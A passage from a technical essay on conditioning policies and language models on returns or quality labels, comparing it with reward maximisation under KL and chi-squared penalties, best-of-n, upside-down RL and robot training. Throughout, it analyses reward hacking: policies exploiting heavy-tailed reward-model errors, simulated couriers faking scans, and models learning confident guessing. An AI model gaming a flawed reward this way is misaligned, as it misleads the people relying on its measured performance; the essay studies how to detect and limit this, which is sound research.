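The measure with rare faults works better up to a threshold of 3, because it is usually exact. At a threshold of 4, faults account for 96% of the accepted trajectories. A true value of 20 is practically impossible, but about one trajectory in 40,000 has a fault of 20 or more. A proxy of 20 therefore indicates a fault and gives almost no information about the true value, so the average true value falls back towards zero, the average for the whole record.

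A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a much lighter tail, then, under some further conditions, the expected true value returns to the base average as we condition on ever higher proxy values. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

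*When Is Goodhart Catastrophic*, an earlier essay from the same project, explains the difference by how the sum of true value and error becomes large. With normal distributions, a large sum is more likely to come from two fairly large contributions than from one enormous one, so a high proxy usually includes some true value. With heavy tails, one enormous contribution is more likely, and it usually comes from whichever quantity has the heavier tail.

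"Catastrophic" here means only that selection achieves nothing in the limit. With independent errors, the average true value never falls below the base average. Some readers of the essay consider independence unrealistic, because a proxy may work in ordinary situations and fail completely in unusual ones. In the courier firm, for example, the error isn't independent of the true value, because a driver who scans parcels in the van delivers fewer of them. Conditioning on many scans can therefore lead to fewer deliveries than average.

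Even a light-tailed error that averages zero at every true value can make a high proxy a poor guide to the true value if the error isn't independent of it. In another of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true value follows the same normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1. Outside that range there is no error, so the proxy is exact for the best trajectories. A very high proxy then almost always comes from an ordinary trajectory with a large error, because an exceptional trajectory has no error to raise its proxy. As the proxy rises, the average true value falls back to zero.

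### What a KL penalty limits

Kwa and colleagues show that the usual KL penalty may not stop a language model from exploiting a flawed reward when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, because the model can gain a lot of reward from an extremely small change in behaviour.

Suppose the original model's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers and average 2,000. A new model that produces them once in 200 answers has an average reward about 10 higher, with a KL divergence of 0.04 nats from the original. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in 200,000 answers, the average also rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is 0.00007 nats. If those rewards are errors, the model has gained 10 points of proxy reward with almost no change in true value.

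A quantilizer with q = 1% could do neither, because the high rewards become 5,000 times as likely in one case and five million times as likely in the other. A limit on chi-squared divergence would also work better than a KL limit, because the chi-squared divergence is about 25 in both cases. But chi-squared limits have a similar weakness when tails are heavier still: if the chance of exceeding x were 1/x^1.5, moving to rarer and larger rewards would bring the chi-squared divergence towards zero as well.

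The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a penalty is more likely to raise the reward and the KL divergence together. Capping the reward also prevents the problem but can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with capped gains and losses has no incentive to stop a loss from growing past the cap.

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, one study scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normally distributed. The study also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence found in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, far less than conditioning could gain with the same divergence. The search covered only a tiny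 part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors.

Reward models can fail even when their errors are not heavy-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found over-optimisation with learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because error and true value are not independent, since the features that earn an answer a mistakenly high score may also make it worse.

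### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, a common way to use a reward model, is closely related to threshold conditioning. It draws n answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. If no two answers have the same score, an answer that beats a fraction F of the model's usual answers becomes n × F^(n−1) times as likely. This factor is at most n, so best-of-n has the same harm bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

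Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers gives the KL divergence:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table compares best-of-100 with sampling from the top 1%.

| Rule | Largest increase in any answer's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 times | 4.61 | 99 |
| Best of 100 | 100 times | 3.62 | 49 |

Best-of-n diverges less because it sometimes returns an answer from below the top 1%, when none of the 100 samples is better.

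The Gao study also bears on whether conditioning is safer than maximisation. A commenter on *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic* says that improvement and over-optimisation occurred at the same relative rate in reinforcement learning as in conditioning. If that summary is right, selecting among a model's own answers gave no clear protection against a flawed reward model. The commenter assumes equal performance by default until a training method does better.

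Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows. They compare its average true reward with that of some good policy and bound the shortfall, which is at most a constant times

C × ln(1/ε)/n + ε × √n

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers, and C is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the good policy from the original model.

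The part with C shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other part grows because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by up to n and the typical error by up to √n. This is the quantilizer bound applied to the reward model's error.

If C is 10, ε is 0.01 and we ignore the unknown constant, the two parts add up to 0.56 with 100 samples, 0.31 with 440 and 1.0 with 10,000. A bound of 1.0 is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1. Huang and colleagues also prove that for some combinations of model and reward, the true shortfall grows roughly in proportion to ε√n. The best n depends on the prompt, and users may have no way to know it.

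Their alternative penalises chi-squared divergence. If r is the estimated reward, the best policy under this penalty is

new probability = old probability × max(0, r − λ)/β

where β is the strength of the penalty and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers below the cut-off get no probability, while the weight of an answer above it grows in a straight line. This is in between a threshold and exponential tilting.

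In the earlier example with eleven plans, the plan with a return of 20 gets a probability of 80% under a chi-squared penalty with a cut-off of 8, a third under the threshold, and nearly 100% under tilting. If the 20 is an error, the penalty still puts most of the probability on that plan unless β is larger.

The algorithm draws a set of answers to estimate λ. It then draws more answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. A larger sample brings the result closer to the ideal formula but doesn't change how strongly the method favours high rewards, whereas in best-of-n the number of samples controls both. With the best choice of β, the bound in the example falls from about 0.31 to 0.03, again ignoring constants.

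Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school-level maths problems. As n grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. The new method's accuracy stayed level at large n, but it still needs a suitable β, and the ideal value depends on the reward model's unknown error. Best-of-n can be nearly as good when the user can tune n and the good policy never needs to make any answer far more likely.

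For a return-conditioned policy, the share of trajectories that reach the target plays much the same role as 1/n. A rarer target makes selection stricter and also allows a larger increase in error, so a user can't change one without changing the other.

### Chi-squared limits on what the policy visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that people usually choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. They require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, across the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. *Reward hacking* occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's.

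If each gain is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy, their theorem states that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]/ρ

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies encounter. This makes it possible to work out when threshold conditioning is guaranteed to help. Keeping the best fraction q has a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1. The table uses a one-step problem with a normally distributed proxy and a correlation of 0.8.

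| Fraction kept | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Best 20% | 1.40 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Best 1% | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

Even with a correlation of 0.8, an improvement is no longer guaranteed once selection narrows to the best 10%, though the last column shows that the outcome may still be good. The two columns differ because a correlation across all behaviour doesn't show how the proxy behaves among the highest scorers.

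The theorem is stated in terms of what a policy encounters because small changes in action can add up. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patients' glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

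The table gives the median true reward, over five training runs, for policies trained by reinforcement learning with different penalties. Higher is better. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed, and the unpenalised policy blocks motorway entrances so that traffic already on the motorway moves faster.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
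|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Maximisation without a penalty was disastrous in every task. The penalty on actions prevented this but hardly improved on the base policy in two tasks, while the chi-squared penalty on situations and actions improved on it in all four. For the language model, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations and actions, and the small advantage of chi-squared over KL is within the variation between runs. Each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a user who can't measure true reward wouldn't know.

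So a maximiser with a suitable penalty can also avoid the worst exploitation, which weakens the case that conditioning is the only safe choice. In a deterministic environment, exact threshold conditioning limits whole trajectories, so it limits what the policy encounters without a separate penalty. Random outcomes can remove this limit, as in the example of the courier on the closed road.

A comment on *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic* notes that chi-squared limits are still restrictive. The new policy can't be vastly more likely than the old one to reach any situation, so the method is probably useful only if the old policy is already capable. The essay on quantilizers makes the same criticism of conditioning.

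### Testing for exploitation of the reward

A test for exploitation needs a second measure that is closer to the true objective, even if it is too expensive to use for every trajectory. The courier firm could phone customers to ask whether their parcels arrived. Researchers who study reward models often use a larger model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for language models. This makes large tests easier to run, but both models may make the same mistakes.

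The firm should first check the highest-scoring recorded trajectories, because a model conditioned on high scores imitates those. A random sample from the whole record would contain too few of them. If the firm plans to condition on the best 1% of days and finds no cheating in 299 randomly chosen days from that group, it can be 95% confident that the rate of cheating there is below 1%. The firm can't check a maximiser this way in advance, because the maximiser may exploit the measure in a way that no recorded driver tried.

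The firm also has to run the policy, since chance and network errors can make it behave differently from the record. It can do this at several targets and plot the numbers of scans and confirmed deliveries. If scans keep rising while deliveries level off, a higher target brings no benefit. If deliveries fall, the policy is over-optimising the proxy, and the firm should lower the target or correct the measure. The trials should include rare situations such as closed roads, where the policy may need unusual behaviour to reach its target.

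## Repeating the procedure on the policy's own data

A single round of conditioning can only select the better part of what the behaviour policy already did. To go further, a developer can run the conditioned policy, record the new trajectories, train on them and repeat, perhaps with a higher target each time. Both small gains and the effects of a flawed reward accumulate over the rounds.

### Starting from random actions

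Srivastava and colleagues built their version of upside-down reinforcement learning around such a loop. It starts with a few episodes of random actions and keeps a store of the best episodes so far, up to a fixed number. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the network on the stored episodes to predict each action from the state, the return that followed and the number of steps left.
2. Take the stored episodes with the highest returns, and draw new target returns from the range between their mean and one standard deviation above it.
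3. Run the policy with those targets and add the new episodes to the store.

If the best episodes have returns of 80, 90 and 100, the new targets lie between 90 and about 98. They rise as better episodes are added to the store, but each one is only slightly above what the policy has already achieved. The next round labels each new episode with the return it actually got.

If only the best episodes are kept, the trained agent may not follow requests for low returns, because it sees low-return examples only early in training.

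The store also makes luck a bigger problem. In the earlier choice between a certain return of 1 and a one-in-four chance of 3, winning gambles have the highest returns, so they eventually fill the store. The policy then gambles every time and averages 0.75. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing targets assumes that high returns are repeatable, which isn't true in every random environment.

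### The Online Decision Transformer

In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) started from a model already trained on recorded data. They filled a store with the best recorded trajectories and then ran the policy for one episode at a time. Each new trajectory replaced the oldest one in the store, and they trained the network for 300 updates before the next episode.

The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action for continuous controls, so it always acts the same way in the same situation. Zheng and colleagues made it output a distribution over actions and sampled from it. They also set a lower limit on the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. The limit applies to the average over a stretch of steps, so the policy can be predictable at some steps if it varies more at others. A version without the randomness became unstable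 during online training.

The table gives scores before and after 200,000 steps of online training. IQL is a value method that also started from the recorded data.

| Data | Online DT before | Online DT after | IQL before | IQL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one middling policy | 67.0 | 97.5 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| Walker, one middling policy | 72.2 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| HalfCheetah, one middling policy | 42.7 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
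| Average of eight locomotion datasets | 69.4 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| Simple maze, reward only at the goal | 53.1 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 89.5 |

The Online Decision Transformer improved much more than IQL but ended at about the same level. Over 60% of its total gain on the locomotion datasets came from the first row, so the average gain overstates the typical benefit.

Zheng and colleagues also trained soft actor-critic, a standard method, using only the 200,000 steps it collected itself. It did much worse on Walker and a four-legged robot, and better on HalfCheetah. This comparison mostly shows the value of starting with recorded data. *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found no work that trained a Decision Transformer online without first training it on recorded data. The survey suggests that performance would suffer severely because the training data would keep changing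 with the policy.

Raising the target was unnecessary on Hopper. A fixed target of twice the expert's return worked better than a target set at a percentile of the stored returns, which rises as the policy improves. Much larger fixed targets did slightly worse and gave more variable results.

The target also lost most of its effect during online training. Before that training, the achieved return on Hopper rose with the target up to about 0.85 on the study's scale. Afterwards, it levelled off at about 0.1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy. This matters for safety because a user could no longer avoid exploiting a flawed reward by asking for a moderate return.

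### Where many rounds lead

These experiments don't show what the loop would do if it continued indefinitely, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether theirs converges at all. Brun and Sun answer the question for exact success conditioning. In their analysis, each round multiplies an action's probability by its value under the current policy and divides by the average value:

πₖ₊₁(a | s) = πₖ(a | s) × Qₖ(s, a) ÷ Vₖ(s)

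The policies' values provably converge to those of the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes takes. The proof covers stochastic environments and tasks with rewards at every step. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, exact updates, and a first policy that has some chance of reward from every state. The earlier proof for reward-weighted regression, which makes the same update, also assumed that every reward is positive and that the first policy gives every action some probability.

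In a one-step task, an action's value never changes, so k rounds multiply its starting probability by its reward k times:

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × r(a)ᵏ

For Russo's two arms, with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. The probability of choosing it is 50.5% after one round, 55% after ten, 88% after 100 and 99% after 230. With success rates of 20% and 80%, the probability exceeds 99% after four rounds.

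The formula also connects repetition with exponential tilting. Since rᵏ equals exp(k × ln r), the policy after k rounds is the one that maximises

average of ln r − (1/k) × KL divergence from the first policy

Each extra round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty for departing from the first policy. In the limit of infinitely many rounds, the penalty disappears and the policy maximises reward alone.

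In longer tasks, repetition can correct a weakness of the first round. The first round of conditioning makes the beginners' queen sacrifice less likely, but each round also makes its winning follow-up more likely. Once the follow-up is common enough, the sacrifice wins more often than other moves, and further rounds make it more likely.

Repeating the procedure can take a long time. Brun and Sun show that, when later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value is at most proportional to 1/εᵖ, where p depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. Standard value methods need only about log(1/ε) rounds when given an exact model of the environment. The 1/εᵖ figure is an upper limit, so the loop may be faster in practice.

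Improvement can also stop early when data is limited. Russo notes that nothing in success conditioning forces the policy to explore, so the procedure could get stuck on a poor policy. Suppose an action accounts for 1% of successes, and a developer fits each new policy to 50 recorded successes. There is a 61% chance that none of the 50 includes the action. A policy that copies the recorded shares would then never take it again, however good it is.

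### Maximising what the labels reward

The theorem guarantees progress only on the reward used for labelling. In the choice between a certain return of 1 and a one-in-four chance of 3, the labels determine which action the policy comes to favour. With faithful labels, which make the chance of success proportional to the return, the probability of the safe action rises from 57% after one round to 99% after 16. If only a return of 3 counts as success, the policy always gambles from the end of the first round onward.

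A flawed measure has a similar effect. Suppose the courier firm calls a day successful if a driver scans enough parcels. Honest days succeed 60% of the time and days with false scans 90% of the time, but drivers cheat on only one day in 1,000. If we treat each day as a single choice, the rate of cheating grows like this:

| Rounds | Days with cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.75% |
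| 10 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 77% |
| 30 | 99.5% |

The single-round guarantee that the new policy is at least as successful as the last by the firm's measure holds in every round. But the limits on how far one round can move the policy don't apply to the whole sequence. Likewise, if a quantilizer keeps the best 10% of the previous round's results each time, three rounds can make an action 1,000 times as likely.

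In theory, the loop cannot discover a form of cheating that the first policy never used. In practice, a neural network usually gives every available action at least a tiny probability. The Online Decision Transformer also deliberately adds randomness to find actions that weren't in the original data. The exploration that lets the policy improve can therefore also lead it to new ways to cheat.

### One gradient step per round

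The connection with reward maximisation is closer still if the developer collects new data after every small update. A *policy gradient* method estimates which change to the network's weights would raise the success rate fastest, and makes a small change in that direction. REINFORCE is a basic method of this kind. Russo proves that, at the start of a round,

direction that best imitates successes = policy gradient ÷ success rate

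If 1% of trajectories succeed, conditioning on success multiplies the weight of each successful trajectory by 100 and gives the others zero weight. The imitation gradient is therefore the REINFORCE gradient multiplied by 100. Dividing by the success rate changes the length of the step but not its direction, so a developer can cancel the difference by adjusting the step size.

Only the network's first step on a given set of data is a policy gradient. Later steps on the same data keep moving the network towards the conditioned version of the policy that collected the data. Russo considers this difference important in practice, because collecting new trajectories often takes far more resources than extra training on old ones.

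A developer who trains a policy to imitate its successes and collects new data from it after each training step is doing ordinary reinforcement learning on the success label, so a method's name is a poor guide to its risks. Collecting data less often keeps the policy closer to recorded behaviour that someone could inspect, but only until the next round.

### When the loop gets stuck

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that a loop of this general kind can fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited data and exact fitting. Its example has two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40%, and the agent gets each goal as its command equally often.

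The best policy always takes the action that matches the command and succeeds 60% of the time. If the loop starts from this policy, the success rate falls to 52% after one round and stays there. "Diverge" in the title means the loop moves away from the best policy, although here it converges to a worse one.

The cause is the relabelling, which mixes deliberate successes with accidental ones because it labels each episode with the goal the agent reached and ignores the goal it was trying to reach. To see the effect of repeating the loop, suppose the earlier ball-throwing robot, which hits the bin it aims at 80% of the time, starts by aiming at random. One version of the loop relabels all its throws by where they landed. The other trains separately for each bin and keeps only the throws that landed in the requested one.

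| Rounds | Success rate with relabelling | Success rate with separate training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 68% | 76% |
| 3 | 68% | 79% |

With relabelling, each round starts from the robot's average behaviour across both commands, which is always an even split between left and right, so the previous round's progress is lost. With separate training, each round starts from the previous round's policy for that bin, so the success rate approaches 80%.

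Both this result and Brun and Sun's theorem allow chance, but the theorem assumes that the definition of success stays fixed and that each round builds on the policy for that definition. Relabelling across commands breaks the second assumption. In this example, relabelling does no harm if the environment is deterministic, because every ball in the left bin then comes from a throw aimed left.

Štrupl and colleagues prove more generally that the failure occurs whenever, one step from the end, two goals have different best actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

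In a one-step task, a return-conditioned policy can avoid the averaging if the developer collects all new data with one target that the policy sometimes reaches. The loop then converges to the policy most likely to achieve that exact return, which may mean taking the gamble. If the target is twice the expert's return, no trajectory ever reaches it, so the result depends on how the network generalises, which neither analysis covers.

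Many practical environments are only slightly random. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) examine whether the guarantee for deterministic environments still holds with a little noise. They prove that, after any fixed number of rounds, success rates change only slightly if the noise is small enough. For an unlimited number of rounds, they prove this only in special cases, such as when the deterministic version of the environment has a single best policy.

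Štrupl and colleagues also find that success rates can change sharply after a tiny change to an environment that already involves chance. A policy that works in a simulator could therefore do much worse in a real environment that differs only slightly. Mixing a little random action into each new policy allows a more general proof, and they say the resulting procedure closely approximates the Online Decision Transformer. All these results are for small, exactly solved problems, so they don't show how a large network would behave.

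### How quickly would bad behaviour spread?

A policy trained only on recorded data makes no mistakes in the world until someone runs it. Online training loses this advantage, but it is arguably still safer than other reinforcement learning. A bad strategy is rare in the data when the policy first finds it, and a model trained to imitate that data will keep assigning it low probability for some time. The strategy should therefore spread slowly enough for people to notice it and correct the reward.

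The courier example supports this if cheating brings only a modest advantage. After five rounds, cheating occurs on fewer than 1% of days, but a firm that inspects 300 days then has a 90% chance of finding at least one case. Cheating later rises from 5.5% to 77% of days in only ten rounds, so inspecting late leaves the firm much less time to act.

Cheating spreads much faster when honest success is rare. If honest days succeed 0.9% of the time and days with cheating succeed 90% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 100. The share of days with cheating then goes from 0.1% to 9% after one round and 91% after two. Raising the target each round can cause the same problem, because it keeps honest success rare. Slow spread is therefore due more to easy targets and the small advantage of cheating than to imitation itself.

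A second proposal is to keep a fixed share of human data, such as half, in every round. The Online Decision Transformer instead gradually replaces old trajectories with new ones. In the original courier example, where cheating makes success 1.5 times as likely, mixing in the drivers' records before each selection would hold cheating at about 0.3% indefinitely. But if cheating made success four times as likely, it would rise to about 67% with the same mix.

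In this simple model, when half the data is human, a rare behaviour stays rare only if it less than doubles the chance of success. With 90% human data, the limit is a factor of ten. The human data limits drift by limiting improvement of every kind, so an honest but unusual route that makes success 1.5 times as likely would also stay at about 0.3%.

The real environment drives the change in all these cases. If a model generated whole trajectories, including the rewards, and trained on all of them without selection, the updates would cancel out on average because the model would already give its own samples the right probabilities. New information enters only when the environment returns a real outcome and someone measures it, so an error in the measurement affects every round.

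Neither prediction about online training seems to have been tested directly. Zheng and colleagues evaluated the policy on the same reward it trained on, so their experiments can't test either prediction. A better test would start from human play in a game with a known scoring bug, such as Qbert on Atari. It would record how many training rounds pass between the first use of the bug and when most episodes use it, with and without a fixed share of human data. Running the same test on a policy gradient method with a KL penalty would show whether imitation slows the bug's spread more than the penalty does.

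## Conditioning language models and robots on quality labels

Many recent systems condition on a coarse label such as "good" or "bad" instead of a numerical return. A person or a scoring program labels the recorded behaviour, and the model learns to imitate all of it, conditioned on the labels. When the model runs, it always receives the best label.

A user who can choose only from labels in the training data can't request a return that nobody reached. If "good" covers the top fifth of the data, the model also has plenty of examples to learn from, although there may be none for the hardest situations. But the developer still has to choose a target by deciding where "good" begins. With two labels, the method is success conditioning, so a flawed definition of success still leads to a flawed policy.

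### Labels for text

Quark, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early version of this approach for language models. The model writes continuations of many prompts, and a scoring program rates them. Quark sorts the continuations by score into groups of equal size and assigns each group a *reward token*, a marker added to the model's input. It then trains the model to reproduce each group's text after that group's token, with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. In the next round, the model writes new text using the best group's token, and Quark sorts the enlarged collection again.

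In one test, GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations for each harmless prompt. The original model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. Quark reduced this to 3.5%, and PPO, a standard policy gradient method, to 4.4%. The same program scored toxicity in training and in the test, but human raters also judged Quark's text less toxic than the original model's.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels from the start of training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, marking each sentence or line of code as good or bad. Despite the paper's title, the labels came from automated tools: a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a style checker for Python code. When given the "good" marker, the models produced up to ten times less undesirable content than ordinary models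 and did about as well on other language tasks. The same tools measured the undesirable content, so the experiment shows that the labels control what the tools measure, but it does not show that people would prefer the text.

### The chance that remains

Text generation is a deterministic environment, so chance doesn't affect what the model's actions do to the text. If an accurate grader scores the finished answer from its text alone, the same answer to the same question always gets the same label.

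A model's lack of knowledge can still have the same effect as chance. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, and it either guesses or admits that it doesn't know. A quarter of the guesses are right. If only right answers are labelled good, every good example is a guess, so the conditioned model learns to guess confidently.

Users are another source of chance. Suppose people ask an assistant for a flight to Birmingham without saying whether they mean England or Alabama. If the assistant asks which one, it always gets a rating of 4 out of 5. If it guesses, it gets a 5 when it is right, which happens 60% of the time, and a 1 otherwise, for an average of 3.4. If only a 5 counts as good, an assistant conditioned on good ratings always guesses. If a 4 counts too, and the recorded assistant asked and guessed equally often, the conditioned assistant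 asks 62.5% of the time.

Tools add chance in a similar way, since a search engine may time out during a good conversation and respond during a bad one.

Graders can also make mistakes, which matter most when success is rare. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a model solves half its problems, 90% of the answers that pass are correct, but if it solves only 1%, about 8% are. Conditioning on a pass still improves the model in the second case, but most of the answers it learns to imitate are wrong.

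### Reward tokens for variety

Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, use reward tokens to improve ordinary reinforcement learning. Their starting point is GRPO, a policy gradient method for language models that samples a group of answers to each prompt. It gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their rewards. Equal rewards are common after a developer has fine-tuned the model on expert examples. If the model succeeds 95% of the time, all five answers in a group succeed 77% of the time.

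Zhong and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on equal numbers of successes and failures, each labelled with a high-reward or low-reward token. During reinforcement learning, they give each answer in a group one of the two tokens at random. If the model succeeds 95% of the time with the high token and 5% with the low one, all five rewards in a group are now the same only 6% of the time.

They prove that the expected variance of rewards within a group is at least

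(G − 1)/G × p(1 − p) × ε²

where G is the group size, p is the chance of the high token and ε is the smallest gap between the two tokens' average rewards. With G = 5, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.9, the variance is at least 0.16.

More variance in rewards doesn't always mean more information. If every answer with the high token succeeds, the advantage of these answers depends only on how the low-token answers did, and the updates from the high-token answers cancel out on average. The model can still learn from the low-token answers, but this helps only if what it learns carries over to the high token. Reinforcement learning also rewards success under both tokens, so over time the low token could stop producing failures.

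The test used 80 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model uses software tools over several turns, for example to move files or manage support tickets.

| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0% |
| Expert examples | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Expert examples | GRPO with tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
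| Successes and failures with tokens | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Successes and failures with tokens | GRPO with tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Using tokens during reinforcement learning helped only models that had already learned what the tokens meant. Of these, Qwen solved nine more tasks and LLaMA two more. The larger gain for Qwen came from the fine-tuning, but other training settings also differed in that comparison. The expert-example baseline models made two passes through their fine-tuning data instead of five, and the listed batch size for baseline reinforcement learning was 64 instead of 256.

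Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the tokens simply made the model more random. In the best Qwen run, entropy fell by about half during training while reward rose, so randomness is unlikely to explain the higher reward.

The reward in this study comes from a program that checks that the final state of the files and accounts matches the reference solution and that the model made every required tool call. This strict check leaves less room for exploitation than a learned score does, but the study had no separate measure of quality, such as user satisfaction.

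### Training a robot on its own attempts

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applies quality labels to robot movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and a model trained with it, also called π\*0.6. This *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two robot arms.

Amin and colleagues first train the model on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, covering many tasks and robots. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task and begin a loop:

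1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, a human operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
3. The program uses these predictions to compute the advantage of each recorded movement and labels it positive or negative.
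4. The robot model trains on all the movements, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input.
5. The robot uses the positive label for its next attempts.

To compute an advantage, the program compares predictions 50 steps apart:

advantage = predicted steps left at the start − 50 − predicted steps left at the end

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt, and the value function predicts that it needs 400 more steps.

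| What the robot does in the next 50 steps | Predicted steps left at the end | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Folds a sleeve quickly | 320 | +30 |
| Smooths the shirt slowly | 370 | −20 |
| Drops the shirt | 450 | −100 |

Only movements with an advantage above a threshold get the positive label. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts qualifies. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered this share to about 10%. Human corrections always get the positive label because the researchers assume the operator's actions are good.

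The value function learns from the actual outcomes of attempts, so it doesn't build estimates on other estimates as many value methods do. The program also evaluates only movements that a person or robot has made, rather than searching for untried movements with a high predicted value. Errors can still lead to bad labels. If the value function scores a badly folded shirt as finished, the movements that produced it may be labelled good. People can correct this error in the next round of labelling if they notice the bad folds.

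Each round keeps the earlier data but restarts both networks from their original pretrained versions. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds.

### What the robots achieved

The main tasks were folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The researchers measured the success rate and the number of successes per hour, and human raters judged several aspects of each attempt to decide whether it succeeded. These measures are close to the true objective because they depend on a person's judgement of the finished work, not on the value function's prediction.

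The final model had more than twice as many successes per hour on espresso and the harder laundry task as it did before learning from its own attempts, and roughly half the failure rate. Its success rate was at least 90% on every main task except the harder laundry one.

On the T-shirts and shorts task, two rounds of training raised successes per hour by 50%. Each round used 300 attempts with no human corrections. In box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled after the second. Each box assembly round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections.

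Another test redefined success as folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of training, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learned this without human corrections, but the appendix mentions correction data for this experiment, so it's unclear how much the robot learned on its own.

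Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with higher advantages more strongly. They trained both methods on the final RECAP model's data for folding T-shirts and shorts, and both achieved far fewer successes per hour than RECAP. The test doesn't show that RECAP is better than PPO in general, because PPO normally collects new data after every few updates, and here it had to learn from a fixed set.

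### Why an advantage depends less on luck

Suppose a robot prepares an espresso perfectly, and then someone knocks over the cup. A label based on the final result would mark the whole attempt as bad, including the grinding and tamping. An advantage label mainly penalises the movements just before the spill, because the value function predicted success until then.

The advantage replaces the actual result of the later steps with a prediction that averages over many attempts, but luck within the 50-step window still affects the label. If the robot throws a shirt and it happens to land flat, the throw gets a high advantage even if most such throws leave the shirt crumpled.

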